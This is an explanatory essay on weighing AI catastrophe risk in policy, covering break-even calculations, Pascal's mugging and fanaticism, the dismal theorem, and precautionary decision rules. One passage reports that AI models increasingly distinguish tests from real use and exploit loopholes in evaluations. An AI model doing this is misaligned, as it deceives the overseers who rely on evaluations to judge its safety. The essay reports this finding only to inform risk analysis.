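The odds of acceleration also matter more for some measures than for others. A measure that removes a tenth of the risk on the rapid path, and none on the slow path, lowers the total by 0.2 percentage points in the first example and 0.05 in the second, so its break-even cost is four times as high in the first. A measure that removes a tenth of the risk on both paths lowers the total by 0.36 or 0.24 points, so officials could disagree widely about scaling and still agree to fund it. They could also agree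 on measures against some everyday harms. The median expert expects the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to be $46 billion after slow progress and $70 billion after rapid progress. A defence that cost $3 billion a year and prevented a tenth of these losses would pay for itself either way.

The totals of 3.6 and 2.4 percent are approximations. The institute's summary gives no figure for LEAP's moderate scenario, and treating it as slow probably makes the total too low. If the risk were 5 percent after moderate progress, and the chances of rapid, moderate and slow progress were 20, 50 and 30 percent, the total would be 5.1 percent. That is 1.5 points above the 3.6 percent estimate, a bigger change than the 1.2-point drop from cutting the chance of rapid progress from 20 to 5 percent.

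Combining medians causes a separate problem, because the expert with the median answer for rapid progress may not be the one with the median answer for slow progress. The choice between median and average also matters. If three experts put the risk after rapid progress at 2, 10 and 45 percent, replacing the median of 10 with the average of 19 would raise the total from 3.6 to 5.4 percent. Experts who fear AI most may also expect the fastest progress, which would further raise the average of all the experts' individual totals. It would be better to ask each expert for the chance of each of the three scenarios and the risk in each, calculate each expert's total, and then combine the totals. The scenarios also stop in 2030, so the slow path includes worlds where AI accelerates in 2035.

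### How much risk faster growth is worth

Acceleration could also make people much richer and healthier, and a government might accept some danger in return. Jones (2023) examines how much in *The A.I. Dilemma*. In his simpler model, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year that people use it. He calls both numbers illustrative. A year of life for an American is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times a year's consumption. The expected loss from using AI for another year is therefore about 6 percent of a year's consumption, while the gain is 10 percent. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption, and they should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption.

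How soon people should stop depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as they get richer. With log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The value of a year of life then rises so slowly that consumption must grow 55-fold before they should stop. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction by then is 1 − exp(−0.4), or 33 percent. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, each doubling adds half as much wellbeing as the one before, and people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk. With a coefficient of 3, the total risk they run before stopping is 2 percent. If the annual risk of extinction is 2 percent instead of 1, they should not start at all, even with log utility.

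His second model replaces the yearly risk of extinction with a one-time risk at the start, and assumes that AI can improve medicine. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to log utility | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Coefficient of 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Coefficient of 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

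Jones's slides give the acceptable risk as "2% or less" for coefficients of 2 or 3, but his table puts it at almost 5 percent for a coefficient of 2. With either coefficient, even unlimited wealth adds little because wellbeing has a ceiling, but the model sets no such limit on the gains from longer lives. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and someone who would otherwise die of cancer can reasonably accept some risk of dying from AI. The acceptable risk therefore depends more on whether AI would cure diseases than on how rich it would make people.

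*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) is more cautious. It finds that with realistic risk aversion, a planner who cannot reduce the risk of extinction to zero may prefer not to develop AI that can do all human work. This reverses only if wellbeing can rise without limit as consumption grows, and even then the planner would pay a great deal to lower the risk. Jones acknowledges that his model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risks in the table.

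### Common errors in the calculation

An estimate of a precaution's cost is too low if it leaves out the benefits lost to delay. Suppose the $10 billion programme also delays useful AI by a month, and that this AI would have added one percentage point to annual growth, the difference economists expected from rapid progress. In a $31 trillion economy, the delay costs about $26 billion in the first year alone. This raises the full cost to about $36 billion and the break-even probability from 2.5 to 9 percent. Emergency powers cause such a delay only if they are used, so a government should multiply the delay's cost by the chance of using them.

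*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) measures the benefits in lives. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. If people have 40 years left on average, and a successful launch would extend that to 1,400, then launching immediately beats never launching as long as (1 − x)·1400 > 40, where x is the risk that everyone dies, which is true for any risk below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

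Most proposals would delay superintelligence, not ban it. Waiting another year makes sense if safety research raises the chance of success by a larger percentage, in relative terms, than a person's risk of dying that year. For someone with 40 years left, that risk is roughly 2.5 percent. Suppose that launching now carries a 50 percent risk and that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of waiting raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 percent, a relative gain of 10 percent. After about nine years the risk has fallen to 20 percent, and another year would improve the odds by only 2.5 percent, which no longer exceeds the risk of dying. Most of the delays in Bostrom's cases are shorter than ten years. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential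 Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds pauses to Jones's earlier model. After correcting his code in August 2025, Houlden found that some pause was optimal under certain assumptions.

Bostrom counts only people who are alive today. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that this leaves out future generations, ignores what people want, and would let a few developers risk everyone's life without asking. He thinks taking that risk needs the consent of a solid majority of humanity. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replies that concern for existing people may be one part of a fuller moral view and is worth studying by itself. That is a fair defence of the exercise, but it means the 97 percent figure is no guide to policy. In earlier work, Bostrom showed that when future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk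 of extinction.

A measure's cost should be weighed against the part of the risk that the measure removes, but it is often weighed against the whole risk. In the LEAP answers, the risk by 2100 is eight percentage points higher after rapid progress than after slow progress, but a law that slowed AI would not necessarily reduce the risk by eight points. A world where AI is slow because scaling has hit a technical limit differs in many ways from one where a government is holding companies back. Companies may also respond to a measure in ways that reduce its benefit. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models what happens when safety research becomes 25 percent more productive. If companies kept their pace, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. In the model, competing companies use some of the extra safety to go faster, so the risk falls only to 66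 percent. A government that counted on the full 12-point reduction would overstate the benefit by a third.

Finally, a single best guess for each input can give the wrong answer when the inputs are related. In the original example, the programme prevents 20 percent of a $2 trillion loss. Suppose these figures are averages of two equally likely cases. In the first, the attack costs $1 trillion and the programme prevents 35 percent of the loss. In the second, a more sophisticated attack costs $3 trillion and the programme prevents only 5 percent. The programme saves $350 billion in the first case and $150 billion in the second, an average of $250 billion instead of $400 billion, which raises the break-even probability to 4 percent. An official who puts the chance of an attack at 3 percent would fund the programme based on the best guesses but reject it after working through both cases.

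## When tiny probabilities dominate the calculation

The break-even probability of a precaution falls as the loss it would prevent grows. The $10 billion programme to protect hospitals and power grids, for example, would break even at 0.0025 percent instead of 2.5 percent if it prevented a loss a thousand times larger. If losses have no upper limit, some imaginable disaster is always large enough to justify the programme, however unlikely it is. Every way philosophers have found to avoid this conclusion has a serious drawback.

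### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of simulated people. The name comes from Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal life outweighs any worldly sacrifice, but the stakes in the mugging are finite.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day and puts the chance that the mugger can and will repay him at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The expected gain is now 100 happy days, against the loss of one, so Pascal, who maximises expected value, hands over the wallet.

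Giving bigger promises lower probabilities may not solve the problem, Yudkowsky explains, because the size of a promise can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. In a standard formal version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis loses half its probability for each extra bit of information needed to describe it. But a short description can specify a gigantic number. Changing "10^100 people" to "10^(10^100) people" takes only a few more symbols. If they add 30 bits to the description, the probability falls by a factor of about a billion, while the number of people grows by a factor with more zeros than there are atoms in the observable universe.

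The economist Robin Hanson suggested a harsher penalty, under which a stranger's claim to control the fate of many people becomes less likely as the number of people rises. Yudkowsky later objected that anyone who followed this rule would have to reject even overwhelming evidence that she could affect a vast population. Others reply that paying the mugger might be as likely to kill those people as to save them. But this reply works only if the two probabilities are exactly equal, because with stakes this large even a tiny difference would determine whether to pay.

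### Fifty thousand good trades

It is easy to refuse the mugger, but much harder to find a consistent rule for refusing. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9 percent chance of working. He then keeps offering further swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

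| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

Every trade looks excellent, yet someone who makes all of them gives up a guaranteed year of life and almost certainly dies that night. If each ticket is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first. Accepting that conclusion is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. It holds that for any sure gain and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make a gamble at that probability better than the sure gain.

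A person who refuses one of the trades is timid, in their terms, because at that point she thinks no prize, however large, makes up for a slight fall in probability. The only other option is to accept that each ticket is better than the one before it but deny that the last is better than the first, which makes her preferences non-transitive. If her preferences form a cycle, she may pay a small fee for every swap and end up with the ticket she started with.

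Timidity is less plausible when the probabilities are more ordinary. Suppose a machine has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. A new design would save 10,000 instead, except that in 1 percent of the cases where the old one would have worked, it saves only 999. The new design seems clearly better. The next design saves 100,000, or 998 in that same 1 percent of cases. After a thousand such changes, the machine has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. A theory that is timid about this drop from 10 to 9.9 percent must rank the last design no higher than the first. It must therefore imply that at least one of these changes is not an improvement, even though, when the machine works, each change nearly always saves ten times as many people and at worst saves one fewer.

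### The case for fanaticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications than accepting it. Most people find fanaticism absurd, but their intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study Wilkinson cites, jurors were as likely to convict someone on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss.

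Wilkinson's most surprising argument starts from stochastic dominance, a principle that nearly all decision theorists accept. Under this principle, one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach at least one level.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a safe option saves one life for certain and a risky one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving an enormous number. Neither dominates the other, so an opponent of fanaticism can prefer the safe option. But the total value of the world also depends on things that neither option affects and nobody knows exactly, such as how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley. Suppose this uncertainty follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very fat tails, with half of its probability within 1,000 lives of the middle. The safe option then adds about 0.03 percentage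 points to the chance that the world's total value exceeds the middle of the curve, and the risky option adds 0.05. If the number of lives the risky option could save is large enough, it also does at least as well at every other level of total value, so it now dominates.

The opponent of fanaticism must therefore choose the risky option. Yet she knows that if she studied the Indus Valley until no uncertainty remained, she would no longer think the risky option better, whatever she learned. This is because adding the same known amount to both options should not change which is better. Wilkinson finds this far more absurd than fanaticism.

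Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, is not persuaded by this argument because the general principle behind it, that one should defer to what one would conclude after learning more, is itself inconsistent with fanaticism. Russell finds the same fault in a related argument by Beckstead and Thomas, which assumes that events nobody can affect should never change the ranking of two options.

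Suppose a lottery saves two lives if a coin first lands heads on the first flip, four if on the second, eight if on the third, and so on. Two other lotteries have the same probabilities, but each prize is one life smaller, so the first lottery dominates each of them. If events elsewhere never matter, two copies of the first lottery must be better than the two inferior ones combined. But Russell shows how to link all the lotteries to the same coin flips so that the two inferior ones together always save as many lives as two copies of the first.

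Fanaticism also has strange results when the first lottery is considered alone. The lottery's expected value is infinite, so a fanatic who had just won any prize would give it back to play again. She must also prefer even the smallest chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward. Restricted versions of the principles can still support fanaticism, and Russell does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true.

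### Ignoring small probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton proposed in 2019 that people should treat small enough probabilities as zero, an idea that the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. Expected value is a good guide for someone who faces the same gamble many times, because the results average out. Monton objects that nobody lives long enough for gambles on tiny probabilities to average out.

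Under the simplest version of this rule, the result depends on how the analyst divides up the outcomes. Suppose the rule ignores any outcome less likely than 1 in 10,000, and an AI catastrophe has a 1 percent chance. If the analyst lists 1,000 equally likely ways it could happen, each has a chance of 1 in 100,000, and the catastrophe drops out of the calculation. Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, tail discounting, which ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at each end, up to a fixed total probability, except to break ties. The 1 percent catastrophe then stays in the calculation however finely the analyst divides it.

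But with any threshold, a tiny difference in probability can outweigh an enormous difference in stakes. A chance of creating 10^80 good lives that falls just below the threshold counts for less than a chance of creating one good life that falls just above it. Ignored risks can also add up. If a regulator approves 10,000 activities, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of disaster, there is a 39 percent chance of at least one disaster.

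Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that discounting often doesn't apply to the cases it is meant for, because most real decisions involve a small change to a moderate probability. If a measure lowers a 50 percent risk of extinction by one part in a billion, tail discounting gives that change its full weight. The obvious fix is to ignore small changes in probability too. Tarsney shows the consequences of this fix through a series of trades, which is easiest to follow with three equally likely states of the world.

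| | Value in state A | Value in state B | Value in state C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After one trade | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After two trades | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After three trades | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each trade adds one unit in every state and then takes four units away in one of them. With a million states, each trade would bring a small gain in every state and a one-in-a-million chance of a large loss. A person who ignores such unlikely losses would accept every trade and be certain to end up worse off. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (Cibinel, 2023) makes a related argument that discounting must either allow fanatical choices or lead to circular preferences.

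Tarsney suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should leave some options unranked. They could then decline many long shots, as long as they let their earlier choices limit later ones to avoid completing a series like this.

### Limiting how much an outcome can matter

A person can also keep every probability in the calculation and cap utility, the number that measures how much an outcome counts in her decisions. If no outcome can count for more than a trillion wallets, the offer to Pascal is worth at most a ten-thousandth of a wallet, so he can refuse it.

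The problem with a ceiling on value is that improvements near it count for almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas consider a coin toss that gives 10 billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If 10 billion years is already close to the ceiling, one should refuse to increase the reward for heads to 10^80 years in exchange for one extra second of misery on tails. The ceiling also makes the importance of today's choices depend on distant events. Lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty could count as trivial because life had gone well in remote galaxies long ago.

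A ceiling on utility doesn't reliably reduce the weight of extinction either. Tarsney describes someone who thinks extinction is unlikely and the future will otherwise be very good. If she saves one life, she will probably be improving a world already near the ceiling, so the gain in utility is tiny. Preventing extinction would move the world from far below the ceiling to near it. She may therefore prefer even a minute reduction in extinction risk to saving a life for certain.

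A more permissive approach requires choosing an option only when it stochastically dominates the other. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney has argued elsewhere that our uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is wide enough for dominance to favour many gambles with a one-in-a-billion chance, and probably much smaller chances too. When the chance is small enough, neither option dominates, and a person may refuse the gamble. Awkwardly, whether someone must take such a gamble then depends partly on how uncertain we are about the number of inhabited planets.

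### The dismal theorem

Small probabilities can also dominate a calculation without a mugger, when an ordinary loss has a fat tail. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman published his "dismal theorem" about how much society should pay now to protect future consumption from climate change. Because there are few data on how bad warming could get, anyone who has to estimate the spread of the risk will see a fat tail, even if the true tail is thin. Under common assumptions about risk aversion, the amount worth paying then has no upper limit.

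In a simplified version with a risk-aversion coefficient of 3, each halving of consumption makes the loss of wellbeing roughly four times as large. If each further halving is half as likely as the one before, it adds about twice as much to the expected loss, and the total grows without limit. If each is one-eighth as likely as the one before, it adds about half as much, and the total is finite.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only in special cases, where the tail is fat enough compared with people's aversion to risk and wellbeing falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. People do not behave as if wellbeing had no lower limit, since they accept small risks of death for money.

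A limit on the worst loss makes the expected loss finite, but its size may then depend mostly on that limit. In the example with the unlimited total, stopping after twenty halvings instead of ten makes the total about a thousand times larger. Weitzman accepted that a limit was needed and stressed how much the result depended on it.

Wilkinson raises a worse possibility in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*. If the value of humanity's future follows something like a Cauchy distribution, it has no average, because the expected gains and losses are both infinite and their sum is undefined. Expected value theory alone would then imply that no real-world option is better than any other.

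The dismal theorem does not affect the firm with the data-centre loan, because its losses are limited, or Jones's estimates of AI safety spending, because he treats extinction as a large but finite loss. It becomes a problem for a government that treats the collapse of civilisation as infinitely bad, or that keeps considering larger disasters without asking how quickly their probabilities fall.

### Large risks and small contributions

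Most published estimates of AI risk, such as the LEAP experts' 2 to 10 percent by 2100, are too large to raise these puzzles. The estimates may be wrong, but acting on a 2 percent risk does not require fanaticism. An Effective Altruism Forum entry, also called *Pascal's mugging*, notes that people sometimes misapply the term to any high-stakes decision, regardless of the probability.

Suppose that a single donor or official can lower the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. With 8 billion people alive, that saves eight lives in expectation. The best health charities can save eight lives for $40,000, at $5,000 each, so the donor would do better to give to them unless the reduction in risk costs less than that. On Jones's assumptions, it would cost about $9 million. But this is an objection to the cost, and it would apply equally if the same money were guaranteed to save eight lives.

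No one can measure a one-in-a-billion change in risk, or even be sure of its direction. If the official's work has a 60 percent chance of lowering the risk by that amount and a 40 percent chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected number of lives saved falls from eight to 1.6.

A group can make a bad decision if its members judge each contribution separately. Suppose that the risk is 5 percent and that ten million people could each lower it by one in a billion. Together they would lower it to 4 percent and save 80 million lives in expectation. But if each of them ignored any effect smaller than one in a million, none would contribute. Voting has the same structure, since one vote is very unlikely to decide an election, even though all the votes together certainly do.

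Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that all but the most risk-averse people would want to maximise expected value across a long series of decisions, and that this is a reason to do so in each one. Wilkinson similarly replies to Monton that how well the world goes depends on the choices of very many people, so even rare successes will eventually occur. Both arguments are more convincing for independent gambles, such as funding many unrelated medical trials, than for AI safety, where the ten million contributors are all betting on the same event and there is a 99 percent chance that their combined effort won't affect whether humanity survives. Still, a 1 percent chance of preventing extinction is well above any threshold that Monton's approach would plausibly use.

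The next donor to a worthwhile group effort may achieve much less than the average one if the best projects already have enough money, so her contribution may not be worthwhile. She should estimate what her own money would add, then check that estimate against what the whole group could plausibly achieve. For example, if $1,000 lowers the risk by one in a million, then at the same rate $50 million would eliminate a 5 percent risk, which is hard to believe.

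Tiny probabilities can dominate the calculation when it includes future generations. Tarsney cites an estimate by Bostrom that an interstellar civilisation could support at least 10^52 lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10^30 would then be worth 10^22 lives, far more than any ordinary good deed. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021), a stranger in a pub uses this kind of reasoning to ask for a free pint, arguing that everyday actions have some minuscule chance of affecting humanity's long-term future.

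### Testing whether a remote scenario decides the answer

A planner can test whether a recommendation depends on very unlikely scenarios by listing the scenarios behind it, capping the largest losses, removing the probabilities with the least evidence, and checking whether the decision changes. In an example with invented figures, a government is considering emergency powers that would reduce the harm in three scenarios. The planner caps losses at $3.4 quadrillion, the value assigned to the lives of all living Americans.

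| Scenario | Probability | Loss prevented | Expected saving | Expected saving with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cyberattack | 5% | $60 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| AI disaster that cripples the economy | 0.1% | $5 trillion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Extinction, counting future generations | 1 in 10 million | $1 quintillion | $100 billion | $0.34 billion |
| Total | | | $108 billion | $8.34 billion |

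If the powers cost $2 billion, they are worth having even if the planner counts only the cyberattack. Suppose a more drastic version prevents the same losses but costs $50 billion. It appears worthwhile only because of the extinction scenario, and no longer does once she caps the loss. Even with a cap ten times as high, the total is only $11.4 billion.

A decision-maker should use the quality of the evidence, rather than the size of the probability, to decide which scenarios to remove from the calculation. A tiny probability for an asteroid strike may be far better supported than a 3 percent probability for an AI disaster. She should also combine similar scenarios before removing any, so that she does not exclude a substantial risk because someone has split it into many small ones.

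The test uses a ceiling and a threshold, so it has the same faults as the theories that rely on them, and failing it does not prove a measure wrong. A minister may believe that future generations are worth a quintillion dollars, but the case for the $50 billion version then depends on that belief and on a guess of 1 in 10 million, and the minister should defend both openly. If someone can double the recommended budget by assuming a larger future population, without any new evidence about AI, the government should look for better evidence on the extinction scenario or buy the $2 billion version first.

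## Precautionary rules and choices made without probabilities

Officials who cannot agree on a probability may want a rule that works without one. The best known is the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require action against serious harm before anyone has proved that it will occur. Its supporters cite cases such as asbestos, where regulators waited for proof that the material caused lung disease and got it too late to prevent severe damage.

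### Weak, strong and catastrophic precaution

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts two influential wordings of the principle. Under the Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This version is weak because it rules out one excuse for waiting without requiring anyone to act. The Wingspread Statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if some cause-and-effect links are unproven, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

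AI companies have already come close to applying the weak version. According to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Nobody had shown that the models would provide such help. Under the strong version, a regulator could have kept them off the market until the companies showed that they would not help novices in this way.

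Under the strong version, a regulator can set a standard of evidence for safety and ask the developer to meet it. The regulator doesn't have to demand absolute proof, which no company could give. Having to meet the standard also gives the developer a reason to test its product, which it would have reason to avoid if it could sell until somebody else showed harm. This incentive matters for AI because developers hold much of the best evidence, as Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment made clear.

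A third version applies only to disasters. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends taking precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. He argues that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of very large losses, and that politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits in the distant future. The philosopher Lauren Hartzell-Nichols proposes a more detailed version with eight conditions covering what counts as a catastrophe, how much one must know about it and which measures are appropriate.

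### Choosing the best worst case

The usual way to turn precaution into a decision rule is maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires only a ranking of outcomes, not their probabilities, but it can be absurdly cautious. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6, and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because 6 is better than 5. If each option has a 99 percent chance of yielding its better outcome, the first has an average of 6.99, compared with 14.9 for the second.

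The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore proposed in 2006 using maximin only under four conditions, adapted from John Rawls's theory of justice. A government considering a halt to the training of the most advanced AI models could check for them as follows.

| Gardiner's condition | Whether a halt meets it |
|---|---|
| Nobody has reliable probabilities | Largely, since experts' estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of 100 or more |
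| The decision-maker cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees | Doubtful, since those gains could include cures and much faster growth |
| The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes | Yes, if continued training could realistically end in human extinction |
| The outcomes are realistic | Disputed |

Gardiner's everyday example is insurance. A homeowner pays a premium she will hardly miss to avoid a loss she could not bear. He thinks climate change also meets the conditions for precaution, and that people who oppose precaution there are really disputing whether it does.

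Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, replies that the conditions make the decision too easy. When a cheap measure is sure to prevent a catastrophe, many rules recommend it, including some that conflict with maximin in other cases. The easy case gives little guidance when the measure is expensive or might fail. *There is no core to precaution* goes further and argues that no single rule can capture what precaution involves.

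Real policy choices also differ from Rawls's thought experiment, in which one decision-maker faces two well-defined options and one of them guarantees an acceptable result. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) points out that an ambitious climate policy may drive polluting industries abroad, or anger voters into electing a government that does nothing. Similarly, if one country halts AI training, companies may move their training runs abroad, and the next government may lift the ban. Somebody also has to define which training runs the halt covers. A halt by one country therefore does not guarantee the acceptable minimum that Gardiner's argument requires.

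### When a halt and a race could both end in disaster

The best-known objection to the strong principle is that it forbids everything. Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that most decisions have risks on all sides, so a rule against creating risks would forbid regulation, inaction "and every step in between". The principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks.

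AI policy is an unusually clear case of the strong precautionary principle forbidding conflicting options. If companies race to build more capable systems, they could build one that nobody can control, so the principle forbids the race. But a halt could hand the lead to a rival state that takes fewer precautions and builds the same uncontrollable system. It could also delay cures for diseases that kill people every day and give ministers powers that they later abuse. The principle therefore forbids a halt too, and even a moderate slowdown, because a slowdown carries some of each danger.

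Maximin does not settle the choice between the race and the halt either. If the worst outcome of both is human extinction, they tie, even if extinction is a hundred times more likely after one than after the other. A supporter of the halt can break the tie by arguing that a rival's AI is too unlikely to count, but that argument relies on a judgment of probability.

Sunstein traces the one-sided view to several mental habits. People mind losses more than missing out on equal gains, they fear dangers that come easily to mind, and they often neglect both probabilities and the side effects of regulation. This would explain why two sensible officials can each call their own policy the cautious one. An official who has spent years studying uncontrollable AI will probably want a halt, while one who has spent years studying a rival's army may want to stay ahead.

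Steel accepts that a precautionary principle is useless if it both requires and forbids the same measure. He responds with a more exact account of proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the threat. In his account, each application of the principle can adjust how bad the harm must be, how much one must know about it, and what one should do. Consistency requires that the version used to support a precaution does not also recommend against it. Among the precautions that pass this test, efficiency favours the least costly.

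Suppose a government starts with the rule "avoid any policy that could possibly lead to catastrophe". The rule fails the consistency test because it both supports and forbids a halt. The government could instead act only against policies for which scientists have a well-supported account of how the catastrophe would happen. If such an account exists for the race but not for the halt, the principle now supports the halt. If there is equally good evidence that a halt would lead to catastrophe by letting a rival overtake, no version of the principle supports it, and the government has to look for another measure. Protecting hospitals and power grids would pass easily, because nobody has a credible account of how that would cause a catastrophe.

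This answers the charge of incoherence well, and it improves on a fixed minimum standard of evidence, which fails whenever a precaution's own side effects also meet the standard. But the principle may then give no guidance on whether to halt or race, the choice people most want it to settle. The result also depends on how much evidence there is for each danger. Judging that is close to judging how likely each danger is, though a government can often do it in words instead of numbers.

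### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.), to which more than 100 experts contributed, aims to help policymakers with the "evidence dilemma" but makes no policy recommendations. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

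Statisticians would call the two mistakes a false positive and a false negative. Scientists usually guard more carefully against false positives, because a false claim distorts later research, while a missed effect can still turn up in the next study. Some philosophers argue that regulators should reverse this preference when a missed danger could kill people. Toxicologists do something similar when they set a limit for humans, typically by dividing a dose that seems safe in animals by 100. An AI regulator could likewise treat a model as dangerous when its test results come close to a limit. But nobody has a unit like the milligram for measuring how much a model helps an attacker, so any safety margin would be partly arbitrary.

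Waiting may also teach governments less than they expect. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A reassuring result is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, and another year of such results may not settle whether to act. This does not show that acting early is better, since a measure built on unreliable tests may not work.

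### One table and three rules

A worked example with invented figures shows how much the choice of rule matters. A government can do nothing to prepare for an acceleration in AI progress, prepare in stages, or prepare fully at once. The table gives its total loss in billions of dollars, including the cost of preparing. The numbers in parentheses show regret, the amount by which each loss exceeds the smallest loss in the same column.

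| | Progress stalls | Progress continues | Progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0 (0) | 10 (0) | 300 (240) |
| Staged preparation | 10 (10) | 15 (5) | 110 (50) |
| Full preparation | 60 (60) | 50 (40) | 60 (0) |

The worst losses are 300 without preparation, 110 with staged preparation and 60 with full preparation, so maximin selects full preparation. Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regrets are 240, 50 and 60 respectively, so it selects staged preparation.

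Expected value requires probabilities. Suppose a stall has a 10 percent chance and acceleration a chance of p, which leaves 0.9 − p for continued progress. The expected losses are then

No preparation: 9 + 290p

Staged preparation: 14.5 + 95p

Full preparation: 51 + 10p

The best choice is no preparation when p is below 2.8 percent, staged preparation from there to about 43 percent, and full preparation above that. Raising the chance of a stall to 30 percent moves the thresholds only to 3.3 and 46 percent. Officials who disagree about the chance of a stall could therefore agree on what to do about acceleration.

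Anyone who follows maximin and chooses full preparation on these figures is acting as if acceleration had at least a 43 percent chance, whether or not she believes it. She might have a good reason, for example that a loss above $100 billion would bring down the government's finances, but then the table understates how bad that loss is and she should correct the table. Likewise, an official who opposes all preparation has to believe that the chance is below about 3 percent.

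Minimax regret has a different weakness: its result can depend on options that nobody chooses. If Parliament rules out the option of no preparation, staged and full preparation tie, each with a largest regret of $50 billion, although none of their losses has changed. Small changes in the estimates can also reverse the result. If acceleration after staged preparation cost $125 billion instead of $110 billion, the largest regret for staged preparation would rise to $65 billion, and the rule would favor full preparation. Under expected value, the same change would lower the upper threshold from 43 to about 37 percent.

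Philosophers disagree about whether maximin or minimax regret is the precautionary rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, but the lake might also recover or die regardless, and the chemical would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Minimax regret favours adding it, because losing a lake that one could have saved is worse than harming the animals for nothing. Maximin favours leaving the lake alone, because the worst outcome is a dead lake with the chemical in it. Hansson considers leaving it alone the cautious choice, whereas defenders of minimax regret think a cautious person should also count the benefits she gives up. In the AI example, by contrast, maximin calls for the most drastic intervention, so neither rule consistently favours acting or holding back.

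Another proposal, from the philosopher Martin Peterson, is to rule out every option that could lead to an outcome worse than some limit. A limit of $200 billion in losses rules out only no preparation, so the government can choose between the other two options. A limit of $100 billion leaves only full preparation. A limit of $50 billion rules out all three options, which is the paralysis Sunstein describes.

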